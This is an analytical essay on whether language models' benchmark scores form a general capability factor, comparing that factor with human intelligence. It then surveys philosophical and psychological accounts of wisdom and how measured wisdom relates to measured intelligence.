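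Part of the difference from humans comes from the tests. People get tired and lose concentration, but a model can answer 10,000 questions in a row, so its score contains less random error. Among the six shortest tests, with at most 52 questions each, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The battery was also narrower than a good human one, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

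Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only *achievement*, meaning knowledge and skills a model acquired in training. Krakauer overstates their position when he says they concluded that it is achievement. To settle the question, researchers would need problems unlike anything in the training data, and the 12 tests included no good measure of fluid intelligence.

### Stronger factors, and a possible decline

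In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so a model's result on any one was a good guide to its results on the rest. The researchers see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

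Krakauer found an even stronger factor with fewer models. His five benchmarks cover exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among the 19 models with scores on all five, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance, compared with 40 to 60% in a typical battery of tests given to people.

He then asked whether the factor had changed over time. For this he left out the science benchmark and analysed the models from each period separately:

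| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with *reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, because these models had a larger lead in hard mathematics and science than in recalling facts. Before that, he thinks, the laboratories had all relied on bigger models and more data, so their models improved at everything together.

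Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. They are too few to show much at all, because with so little data the first component would account for around 60% of the variance on average even if the scores on the four tests were completely unrelated. When he pools all the models released up to each date, the first component never accounts for less than 90% of the variance on these four benchmarks.

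The earlier decline rests on somewhat better evidence. Across all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 77% in mid-2024. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories specialising, but rising scores could also explain it. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach full marks, their scores have less room to differ, which lowers correlations in the same way as range restriction in hiring.

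Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed it from the scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, and he concludes that models gain in one area partly at the expense of another. But removing the factor makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The five benchmarks contribute about equally to it, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a positive score on one benchmark has to be offset by negative scores on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

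### Why models' scores correlate

Some reasons for the correlations have no close parallel in studies of human adults. The most obvious is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer calculates that a model's release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in its score, depending on the benchmark. Spearman had a similar problem with schoolboys of different ages, and adjusted their results for age. If he had tested children from 5 to 15 together without adjusting, the older ones would have done better in every subject, and his correlations would have been misleadingly high.

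Krakauer makes the equivalent adjustment by comparing each model with the level expected for its release date, and the first component falls from 90% to 77%. So the general trend explains some of the factor's strength but not most of it. Models that are better than expected for their release date at programming are usually better than expected at science too.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet. If two companies train on the same textbooks, their models may be good at the same subjects for that reason alone. Laboratories also work to raise their scores on the benchmarks that their customers and rivals watch. A laboratory with more money and staff can do this for every well-known benchmark, which makes scores correlate across benchmarks even if the skills they test have nothing in common. Schools teach to the test as well, but adults taking an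 IQ test have rarely spent years preparing for its questions.

Model size is another shared influence on scores. It is measured by the number of *parameters*, the values set during training. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined how far a general factor merely reflects size, using scores on 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks. One task is to spot which small misspelling of a band's or film's name makes it funny, and another is to work out who is telling the truth.

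A dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, while brain volume explains about 6% of the differences in human IQ. After Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation between human tests.

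Kearns regards the dominant factor as a problem because researchers who want to measure capability may largely be measuring size. But size may make models more capable, much as heavier muscles help an athlete in both weightlifting and the shot put, so a factor that tracks size could still measure capability. The finding is a stronger objection to the view that the factor is a single ability inside the models. A large model may have more room for many separate skills, in which case the factor would resemble the total in Thomson's sampling model.

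Kearns then built a statistical model that accounts for size, in which the dominant factor is replaced by two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a third with 14%. This model also converts the scores to a scale on which a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. A version that used the converted scores but no information about size produced nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore seems to explain most of the change, and the number of factors a researcher finds can depend on how they scale the scores.

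### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers have also built composite scores that give each model one number. The best known is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks. Averaging the results would not work, because few models have taken all 41 benchmarks, and an old model may have a high average only because it took easy ones.

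The method is close to *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where:

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI;
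- D is the benchmark's difficulty;
- a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. As Epoch AI explains, a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that together best fit all the known results.

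This lets the index compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark X, a new one scores 50% on benchmark Y, and a third scores 90% on X and 20% on Y. If *a* is 0.1 for both benchmarks, the third model's capability is about 22 points above the difficulty of X and 14 points below that of Y. Y is therefore 36 points harder than X, and the new model is 36 points more capable than the old one.

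Epoch sets the ECI scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, lists Astra at 167. As with IQ, choosing other reference values would have produced different scores, so a score of 167 does not mean Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

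The formula gives each model a single capability value, so the index is based on the assumption that one dimension is enough and can't be used to test it. The assumption looks reasonable for AI models because their scores correlate strongly across tests. It would be a poor assumption for a group of models in which some were much better at programming and others at reading images.

### A score with a human reference point

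Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, built a score that refers to people directly. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI once its mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a descendant of Carroll's hierarchy:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
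- reasoning about new problems;
- working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them;
- vision, hearing and speed.

Each area contributes up to 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. The definition's website still lists these scores, although stronger models have since come out. Hendrycks and colleagues identify long-term memory storage as an especially serious weakness.

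They give the areas equal weight to reward breadth. But, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in storing memories would score 90%, though a person who could form no new long-term memories would be unable to do most jobs. The same model would score zero with a geometric mean.

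The weights make no difference to a score of 100%, because a model can reach it only with full marks in all ten areas. One could still dispute whether the tests were hard enough or the list was complete. The areas come from research on standard mental tests, so they leave out abilities those tests don't measure, such as avoiding myside bias.

GPT-5's ECI of 150 therefore compares it with other models, while its 57% score measures how much of a particular list of human abilities it has. Neither score means that GPT-5 has a certain fraction of a person's intelligence.

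### Whether people and models find the same things hard

A common scale of difficulty requires test-takers to roughly agree on which tasks are harder. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether they do by giving small groups of people and ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, including the pattern puzzles of Raven's Progressive Matrices.

People solved about 81% of the puzzles in picture form in an earlier study. When the patterns were made of letters and other symbols, nine volunteers solved only about 44%. Models generally did better with symbols than with pictures. Their scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. The comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could easily be much higher, but one would expect a clear relationship among people.

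In another test, participants look for tokens hidden in boxes while trying not to search the same box again needlessly. Eleven people did very well, and nearly perfectly once they had a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models had such a record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description to the picture, although it contained no new information.

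For eight of the ten models, the test versions that were hardest for people were not the hardest for the model. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which matched people about as well as people matched one another. These were among the strongest models in the sample, so the difference may shrink as models improve. Later models may also be better at reading images.

A test may measure different things in a person and a model, even when they get the same score. An arithmetic test written in English measures arithmetic in people who read English well, but partly measures English in those who don't. Psychologists say that a test has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way for different groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against using human tests to evaluate AI, finds that a personality test lacks measurement invariance between people and language models. It argues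 that researchers should check for this property before treating a model's score on a human test as evidence of the same underlying trait. Even without measurement invariance, scores still show which test-taker got more answers right.

### From ranking models to ranking people

A strong general factor among models shows that they can be ranked against one another with little dispute about weights. It does not show that people belong on the same line. Suppose four models and a person take three tests, each marked out of 100:

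| | Science questions | Programming | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1** | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| **Model 2** | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| **Model 3** | 60 | 50 | 15 |
| **Model 4** | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| **Person** | 35 | 15 | 85 |

Among the models, every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1, so the first principal component explains all of the variance. Each model also scores higher on every test than the ones before it, so any positive weighting of the tests ranks the models in the same order.

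The person has no such fixed place. Their science and programming scores fall between those of Model 1 and Model 2, but their score on picture puzzles is more than four times that of the best model. The person's rank therefore depends on how much the picture puzzles count, with the rest of the weight divided equally between the other two tests:

| Weight of picture puzzles | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Person | Person's place |
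|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 14 | 32.5 | 51 | 69.5 | 31 | Below Model 2 |
| **One third** | 11.7 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 45 | Between Models 3 and 4 |
| **50%** | 10 | 22.5 | 35 | 47.5 | 55 | Above Model 4 |

More models of the same kind would not help to place the person, even if thousands of them fell exactly on the line, because their scores contain no information about how much a picture puzzle should count relative to a programming problem. But a later model that scored 100, 90 and 90 would beat the person on every test, so it would rank higher under any positive weights.

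## What philosophers mean by wisdom

The argument from wisdom assumes that a person can be very intelligent but have little wisdom. Most people can think of someone who seems to fit, such as a brilliant surgeon who has fallen out with his whole family. Whether he lacks wisdom depends on what wisdom is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), most theorists agree that wise people think well about how to live. They disagree about whether wise people must also live well, and about whether they must understand anything besides how to live.

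### Aristotle on cleverness and wisdom

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), distinguished three qualities of mind:

- *theoretical wisdom* (sophia) is knowledge of the highest things, such as the heavenly bodies, including the first principles from which the rest follows;
- *practical wisdom* (phronesis) is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act, which includes having good ends;
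- *cleverness* (deinotes) is the ability to reach whatever goal one has set oneself.

Aristotle's examples of theoretical wisdom are Thales and Anaxagoras, early Greek philosophers who knew remarkable and difficult things but were "ignorant of what is to their own advantage". His example of practical wisdom is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general.

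Practical wisdom takes experience, because it deals with particular situations as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less help to a sick person than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thought this was why young people could be excellent mathematicians but never practically wise.

A clever person can have any goal. Suppose a man spends years planning to cheat his business partner and gets the money. He has calculated correctly, but in Aristotle's view he has not deliberated well, because he has won himself "a great evil". Cleverness deserves praise only when the goal is good. It is necessary for practical wisdom but not sufficient.

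Aristotle concluded that bad people cannot be practically wise. Reasoning about what to do starts from an idea of what is best, and he thought wickedness distorts this idea. A swindler's later reasoning may be faultless, but he starts from the mistaken belief that the money is worth more than his honesty.

Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom is probably the oldest detailed version of the claim that intelligence and wisdom differ. Some modern definitions of intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's, are close to what he called cleverness.

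### Knowing what one does not know

In Plato's *Apology*, a friend of Socrates asks the oracle at Delphi whether anyone is wiser than Socrates, and the oracle answers that no one is. Socrates is puzzled, because he does not think he is wise. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen who have a reputation for knowledge. The craftsmen know their trades, but they also claim to know things far outside them, a mistake Socrates does not make.

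Some philosophers have concluded from this story that wisdom is *intellectual humility*, an awareness of the limits of one's knowledge and of the chance that one is wrong. In the simplest version, people are wise to the extent that they believe they are not wise. But many people correctly believe that they are not wise. Another version says that wise people do not think they know the answers to the most important and perplexing questions in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a beginner could also honestly admit to knowing none of the answers.

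A stricter theory also requires people to be accurate about what they do know. In *Wisdom*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sharon Ryan defines a wise person under this theory as someone who, for every claim, believes they know it if and only if they do. This is too demanding, since even Einstein was sometimes wrong about what he knew. It is also too easy to satisfy, because someone who knew only a few trivial things and claimed to know nothing more would count as wise, though nobody would go to them for advice.

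Knowing more would not necessarily make someone wise. Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, imagines someone who knows the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth but might still be unwise. He adds that a being with godlike knowledge might be wise despite having little or no ignorance to be humble about.

Humility is more plausible as one part of wisdom. People who can't tell what they know from what they don't tend to make bad decisions. A walker who wrongly thinks she remembers the way, for instance, won't check the map.

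### Knowing how to live well

The American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *The Examined Life* (1989) that wisdom is what people need to understand to live well, cope with life's central problems and avoid its dangers. He lists many things this involves, including knowing which goals matter most, what must be given up for them, when one has achieved enough of them, and what one's real motives are.

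Whitcomb objects to the word "need" in Nozick's definition. There may be several sets of beliefs that would each enable someone to live well. If so, no single set is necessary, and the definition would make it impossible for anyone to be wise. The definition seems easy to repair by saying that a wise person has at least one such set.

Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, gives a more precise account, in which a wise person must know three things:

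- what is good or important for well-being;
- where they stand in relation to it;
- a strategy for obtaining it.

Grimm describes a man who knows that a loving marriage is important and wrongly thinks he has one, although his selfishness has been damaging it for years. He knows what is good but not how far he is from it, so he does nothing to improve the marriage. Someone else might know that tranquillity is important and that they are far from tranquil, but have no idea what to do about it, and they would not be much use as an adviser either.

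This account leaves open which things are good, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about who is wise. In *Wisdom in Theology* (2014), Grimm applies this to St Paul, who told the Corinthians that God had made the wisdom of the world foolish. On Grimm's reading, Paul thought the Greeks were wrong about what it means to live well, but he was not against wisdom itself. Ranking people by wisdom would therefore require an agreed view of the good life, much as a single score for intelligence requires agreed weights.

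Grimm's requirement of a strategy may count too much knowledge as wisdom. The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares two people who understand life equally well, except that one also knows how to open a blocked airway by piercing the neck. That knowledge could save a life, but it would be odd to call the person who has it wiser. One could limit wisdom to general knowledge about living, but then a wise person could offer less help with the particular difficulties that people usually bring to wise friends.

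### Deep understanding

Whitcomb agrees with Aristotle that there are two kinds of wisdom. For Whitcomb, practical wisdom is knowing how to live well, and theoretical wisdom is deep understanding, or knowing the basic principles that explain things in some field. A theoretically wise chemist can use the laws governing chemical structures to explain many different reactions in the laboratory and outside it.

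In his main argument, Whitcomb compares two people, A and B, who know equally well how to live. A also has all the best knowledge of other kinds, perhaps of physics or metaphysics, and B has little or none. Whitcomb thinks A is wiser, so wisdom cannot consist only of knowing how to live. But he does not think B is more foolish than A, which is strange if foolishness is the absence of wisdom. He explains this by saying that "wiser" makes us think of theoretical wisdom here, while "foolish" makes us think of practical wisdom.

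Grimm replies that when people are asked who is wise, they name Gandhi, Confucius or Socrates rather than great scientists such as Einstein or Stephen Hawking. If deep understanding of physics were another kind of wisdom, some people should name physicists. He cites a survey by Delroy Paulhus and colleagues (2002), in which North American students and adults named intelligent people and wise people. Only the television host Oprah Winfrey was on both lists. This is good evidence that people use the two words differently, but it doesn't show that the qualities rarely go together, since people may have named whoever was most famous for each.

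It also sounds wrong to call someone "wise with respect to mathematics", though a gardener or an investor can be wise in their own field. Grimm thinks this is because mathematicians can often prove their answers, so mathematics calls for intelligence or insight, while gardeners and investors have to judge what matters and how to achieve it without certainty. In his view, "wise" applies mainly to knowing how to live, and to gardening only by analogy.

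Whitcomb may be right that the word "wisdom" has an older, broader use. But deep understanding of chemistry or physics is close to what many people mean by intelligence, or at least by intelligence and study combined. The claim that intelligence can grow without wisdom is therefore easier to defend if "wisdom" means practical wisdom.

### Sharon Ryan's successive definitions

Sharon Ryan has defined wisdom in at least four ways, and each later definition is meant to avoid a problem with an earlier one.

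| Year | What a wise person has | A problem |
|---|---|---|
| **1996** | Freedom, knowledge of how to live well, and a good life that results from this knowledge | A wise person could be enslaved, or have terrible luck |
| **1999** | Knowledge of how to live well, and appreciation of its value | A wise person could become too depressed to value anything |
| **2007** | Wide factual knowledge, knowledge of how to live well, success at it, and very few unjustified beliefs | Most great thinkers of the past were wrong about a great deal |
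| **2012** | Justified beliefs about many academic subjects and about how to live, a commitment to living rationally, and very few unjustified beliefs | A justified belief about how to live could be badly wrong |

The 2007 definition requires knowledge, and a belief has to be true to count as knowledge. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy had good reasons for his beliefs about the solar system, but most of those beliefs were false. Ryan did not think such bad luck should count against anyone's wisdom, so in 2012 she replaced knowledge with justified belief and called the result the Deep Rationality Theory.

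In *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, Fileva and Tresan (2012) object that the theory requires wise people to be too learned. Gandhi, for example, probably did not have well-founded beliefs about everything from art to geography. They also describe a man who reads an argument that people should give up their own children for organ harvesting whenever this would save more lives. The argument contains a mistake so subtle that he can't be blamed for missing it, and the experts he trusts all accept the argument. His belief is justified and he is committed to acting on it, but handing over his children still does not look wise.

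Ryan defended her theory again in 2017, but this objection seems strong. Ptolemy could be wrong about the planets and still give excellent advice about a quarrel between brothers. The man with the organ-harvesting argument is wrong about what matters most, and people would be in danger if they listened to him. Wise people can probably be wrong about a lot of science, but they can't be as wrong about which ends are worth having.

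Grimm makes a similar point about Ryan's example of a wise person who is unknowingly trapped in a computer simulation. In this position, Confucius would still know that friendship is good. But he would think he had friends when he had only "strings of computer code", so he would be badly wrong about where he stood in relation to that good.

### Testing the accounts on four people

Four imaginary people bring out the differences between these accounts:

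- a brilliant general who fights his wars only so that he will have more statues than his rival;
- a humble man who knows very little, and knows that he knows little;
- a sage who knows how to live well but is too depressed to act on it;
- a well-informed villain.

| Is this person wise if wisdom is... | General | Humble man | Sage | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intellectual humility?** | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
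| **Knowing how to live well?** | No | No | Yes | Only if he really knows this |
| **Knowing this and living by it?** | No | No | No | No |
| **Deep understanding of some field?** | Yes, of war | No | Possibly | Yes, of human weaknesses |

The general and the humble man pose little problem for accounts based on living well. As Whitcomb says, people who can get whatever they want but have no idea what to get to live well do not know how to live well. The sage and the villain are more controversial.

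Whitcomb describes a sage who becomes depressed because of a drug he has to take for a fatal illness. The sage no longer wants or values a good life, but he remembers everything he knew about living well, and visitors who press him can still get good advice. Whitcomb thinks it would be unfair to say that the drug had destroyed the sage's wisdom, and that a doctor need not list loss of wisdom among the drug's side effects.

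Ryan answers that a wise person with depression would still live as well as they could and try to get help. Grimm adds that a sage who gives advice is acting on his knowledge, since he is helping other people to live well. Grimm also suggests that someone whose supposed knowledge never affected their actions would not really believe it. He compares such a person to a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but never expects a black student to be clever, so that her beliefs seem to differ from what she says.

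These replies work for the case of someone who could act on what he knows but doesn't care to. They are less convincing for illness. A wise person who is asleep isn't acting on his knowledge either, but nobody thinks he stops being wise. So requiring wise people to succeed in living well is too strict. Some philosophers require only that a wise person be committed or disposed to living well, which allows for sleep and bad luck, though perhaps not for the most severe depression.

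Whitcomb's villain is Mephistopheles, the devil who buys Faust's soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will give Faust a bad life. Whitcomb infers that the devil also knows which advice would give Faust a good one, and so knows how to live well. Grimm points out that this does not follow, since almost anyone can explain how to lose at chess but far fewer people can explain how to win.

Whitcomb's other argument is better. According to legend, the devil was once an angel, and presumably a wise one. If he fell only because his desires changed, and he forgot nothing, it is hard to see why he would have stopped being wise. Grimm replies that the devil's beliefs changed too. He now thinks it better to rule in hell than to serve in heaven, which is a false belief about what is good. He may be "wise in the ways of men", because he understands people's fears and vanities well enough to exploit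 them, but in Grimm's view he is not really wise.

Whether a wicked sage is possible therefore depends on whether someone can fully understand that a life is good and still not want it. Even Whitcomb thinks such people are rare, because those who know how to live well usually try to.

### The argument that wisdom is distinct from intelligence

A common argument for separating the two runs:

1. Wisdom requires good ends, or at least knowledge of which ends are good.
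2. Intelligence requires neither.
3. So a person can be intelligent without being wise.

Fileva and Tresan support both premises with examples. They think nobody can be too wise or put wisdom to bad use, whereas a gifted person may use intelligence to commit fraud. They also hold that wisdom depends on intelligence, which would make intelligence necessary but not sufficient for wisdom.

If the devil is wise, wisdom does not require having good ends. But Whitcomb says that practical wisdom includes knowing, of at least some ends, that achieving them would be enough for a good life. His example therefore does not refute the weaker half of the first premise, that wisdom requires knowledge of good ends, and the argument needs only that half. The difference between having good ends and knowing them still matters to anyone dealing with a powerful person. If wisdom requires only the knowledge, a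 wise ruler need not mean well, and might know exactly what would make the country flourish and do the opposite.

The premise about intelligence is true if intelligence means cleverness, since a clever person can pursue any goal. Bostrom and the Vatican departments use "intelligence" more broadly, to include wisdom or the pursuit of what is good.

There is good reason to count some reasoning about ends as part of intelligence, because intelligent people can use the same skills to examine their goals. A woman who wants to be rich because she thinks it will make her happy can check the evidence on money and happiness. She can notice that her plan to work every weekend conflicts with her wish to know her children. She can also work out what a vague aim, such as being a good friend, would require this week. Other things being equal, a more intelligent person should do all of this better.

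It is less clear that reasoning can correct a person's most basic ends. Someone who cared only about having more statues than his rival might reason perfectly and find no conflict or factual mistake. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the 18th century that reason alone cannot give us our ends. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, belongs to the same tradition. Other philosophers think there are facts about which ends are good, and that careful thinkers can discover them. If they are right, great intelligence would at least make it easier to know which ends are good.

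Aristotle would accept that there are such facts but deny that intelligence is enough to find them. He thought people also need experience and a good character, and that someone with bad habits will reason skilfully from the wrong starting point. His young mathematicians illustrate the need for experience better than the swindler does, because they can be honest and highly intelligent and still lack the experience to judge what matters in a particular situation.

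Wisdom may also take courage. Fileva and Tresan describe a colonel who receives an order to send his troops up a hill. He thinks that obeying would be immoral, but that refusing could mean prison for him and disgrace for his family. He needs good judgment to decide what matters most, and then the strength to accept the loss. No ordinary definition of intelligence includes that strength. If wisdom includes it, someone who reasoned perfectly about ends could still be unwise. Whitcomb would presumably disagree, since his depressed sage remains wise without acting.

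How much the argument tells us about the world depends on how we define intelligence. If intelligence is only the ability to reach one's goals, whatever they are, the conclusion is true almost by definition, but it doesn't tell us how often intelligent people pursue the wrong goals. If intelligence also includes good judgment about which goals to pursue, the second premise is false, because the same swindler was never as intelligent as he seemed.

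Two qualities can also be distinct and still nearly always occur together. Having a heart is different from having a liver, for example, but a dog that has one also has the other. To find out how often people have intelligence or wisdom without the other, someone has to assess both in the same people.

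## How measured wisdom relates to measured intelligence

When psychologists give the same people tests of wisdom and intelligence, most of the correlations are positive but small. People with high intelligence scores do slightly better than average on wisdom tests, but many of them do badly. How much this tells us about wisdom depends on how good the wisdom tests are, and they are fairly new. In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022) date the first to 1990 and say that there have since been almost as many conceptions of wisdom as teams studying it.

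### Thinking aloud about a life problem

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin defined wisdom as expert knowledge and judgment about the conduct and meaning of life. In their test, the *Berlin wisdom paradigm*, people think aloud about a fictional person's problem. In one task, a 14-year-old girl wants to move out of her family's home immediately, and participants discuss what one should consider and do.

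Trained raters then read a transcript and mark it from 1 to 7, where 7 means a close match to an ideal answer. Each rater handles only one of five criteria. Most of the examples here come from an answer that scored highly:

- *factual knowledge* about people and how they develop, such as that a girl may want to leave because of violence at home or because of ordinary adolescent feelings;
- *procedural knowledge* about handling problems, such as talking to both the girl and her parents before deciding anything;
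- *life-span contextualism*, or attention to someone's age and circumstances, such as noting that girls of 14 are more grown up than they were twenty years ago;
- *value relativism*, or tolerance of other people's values, such as accepting that families differ about when a child should become independent;
- *recognition and management of uncertainty*, such as suggesting a temporary separation and looking at it again later.

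The test has no answer key. Someone who said only that a child belongs with her parents would presumably score low, even if staying at home turned out to be best for this girl.

Some evidence suggests that the marks track what people ordinarily mean by wisdom. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, report that the marks correlated 0.79 with untrained readers' ratings of how wise the answers were. People nominated as wise also regularly scored in the highest range. But the test measures what people say about someone else's problem, and a person can give excellent advice about a stranger's daughter and then lose his temper with his own. Someone knowledgeable but wicked, like the devil in the philosophers' debate, might also score very well.

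### Wise reasoning and self-report

The psychologist Igor Grossmann treats wisdom as a way of reasoning about conflicts. His participants read a newspaper article about a dispute between groups, or a letter to an advice column about a personal quarrel, and say how they think the situation will develop and why. Coders rate whether the person takes the perspectives of those involved, expects that things may change, considers several possible outcomes, recognises the limits of their own knowledge, looks for a compromise, and looks for a resolution. They would give little credit to "He'll never forgive her" and more to "He might forgive her if he learns why she sold the house, but I can't tell from the letter whether he knows."

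Asking people about themselves is cheaper. The sociologist Monika Ardelt's *Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale* has people rate 39 statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover the wish to understand life deeply, the habit of looking at things from several sides, and compassion. Many describe unwise attitudes, so their scoring is reversed. Someone who answers "definitely true of myself" to "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own" gets the lowest mark. Glück, König and colleagues (2013) point out in *How to measure wisdom* that a person could also reject that statement because they think nothing ever goes wrong for them.

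Two other questionnaires cover different qualities. Jeffrey Webster's *Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale* asks about humour, openness, emotions, memories and hard experiences, with items such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life". The *Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory*, by Michael Levenson and colleagues, asks about inner peace and feeling part of a greater whole.

Self-report is a questionable way to measure wisdom, since wise people are supposed to know their own failings and might give themselves low scores. Scores on Webster's wisdom scale correlate at 0.26 with a measure of flattering self-deception, so some people probably score well because they think too highly of themselves.

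### Sternberg's balance theory and the common model

Robert Sternberg, whose theory of practical intelligence was widely criticized, proposed a *balance theory* of wisdom in 1998. In his view, people are wise when they use their intelligence, creativity and knowledge for a common good. This requires them to balance their own interests, other people's interests, and those of larger bodies such as a town or a country, over both the short and the long term, and to judge when to adapt to a situation, change it or leave it. By this account, a factory owner who used his intelligence to dump waste without getting caught would not be acting wisely.

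In Sternberg's theory, wisdom directs intelligence and creativity towards good ends. *Can wisdom guide intelligence and creativity toward prosocial ends?* (2025) reports two studies that tested this. Wisdom was linked to more ethical use of creativity, but not of intelligence. These results only partly support the theory, though two studies are limited evidence.

In 2019 wisdom researchers formed a task force to agree on a definition, and they published their *common wisdom model* the following year. Dong and colleagues summarise its definition as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving in situations that can affect other people. One part is metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, which involves considering several perspectives, reflecting, fitting the solution to the particular case, and showing intellectual humility. The other part is moral and involves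 wanting to find the truth, to balance one's own interests against other people's, and to recognise the humanity one shares with outsiders.

The moral part of wisdom would exclude the devil, but the performance tests mostly measure the other part. None of the five Berlin criteria covers whether the speaker cares what happens to the girl.

### Everyday opinion

Sternberg reported in 1985 that people's ideas of wisdom and intelligence overlap a great deal. He asked professors in several fields, and people outside universities, to rate how typical various behaviours were of an ideally wise person and of an ideally intelligent one. Across the groups, the median correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.68.

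This number means that a behaviour people consider typical of wisdom, such as thinking a problem through, is usually one they consider typical of intelligence too. It does not mean that wise people are usually intelligent. Nearly everyone might agree that good teachers and good actors both speak clearly, but we still wouldn't know whether teachers can act. This reading fits Paulhus's survey, in which people named almost entirely different individuals as wise and as intelligent.

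### Scores from the same people

Staudinger and colleagues tested 125 adults in and around Berlin, aged 19 to 87, with jobs ranging from farmer to civil servant. Each participant discussed three life problems and completed four intelligence tests and many personality scales. Wisdom scores correlated 0.34 with vocabulary, 0.29 with a version of Raven's pattern puzzles, and 0.24 with practical knowledge, such as what a funnel is. The fourth test measured how fast people could copy symbols, and its scores had no significant correlation with wisdom. Openness to new experience had a stronger correlation with wisdom, 0.42, than any of the intelligence tests.

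Together, the four intelligence tests explained 16% of the variation in wisdom scores, and twelve personality scales explained 30%. Another 17 scales explained 40%. Staudinger and colleagues placed these between personality and intelligence because they covered creativity, social skill and styles of thinking. Part of the difference comes from the number of scales, because in a sample this size even a useless scale explains a little by chance. The usual adjustment for this lowers the figures to about 13%, 22% and 30%.

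In a further analysis with the ten best predictors, intelligence added only 2% to what the other scales already explained. Another 13% was shared between intelligence and the other scales, and no statistical method can determine which of them is responsible for it, so intelligence may matter more than the 2% suggests. The result also depends on which tests are classified as intelligence tests. One of the creativity tests asked people to think of as many titles for a story as they could in four minutes, and that kind of fluency would be part of intelligence in Carroll's hierarchy.

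The 33 scales together left half of the variation unexplained, and not all of that was error. Even with the scales taken into account, knowing how someone did on two of the life problems improved the prediction for the third by 7 to 25 percentage points. So the test measures something that the scales miss. That might be wisdom, but it might also be a readiness to talk at length about other people's troubles, which could carry over from one problem to the next.

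Glück and colleagues found weaker links in Austria. They asked through newspapers and the radio for nominations of particularly wise people, and compared 47 nominees with 123 others. The correlations between four wisdom measures and two tests of intelligence were:

| | Pattern reasoning (fluid) | Vocabulary (crystallized) |
|---|---|---|
| **Webster's scale** | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| **Ardelt's scale** | 0.22 | 0.14 |
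| **Self-Transcendence Inventory** | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| **Berlin paradigm** | 0.10 | 0.13 |

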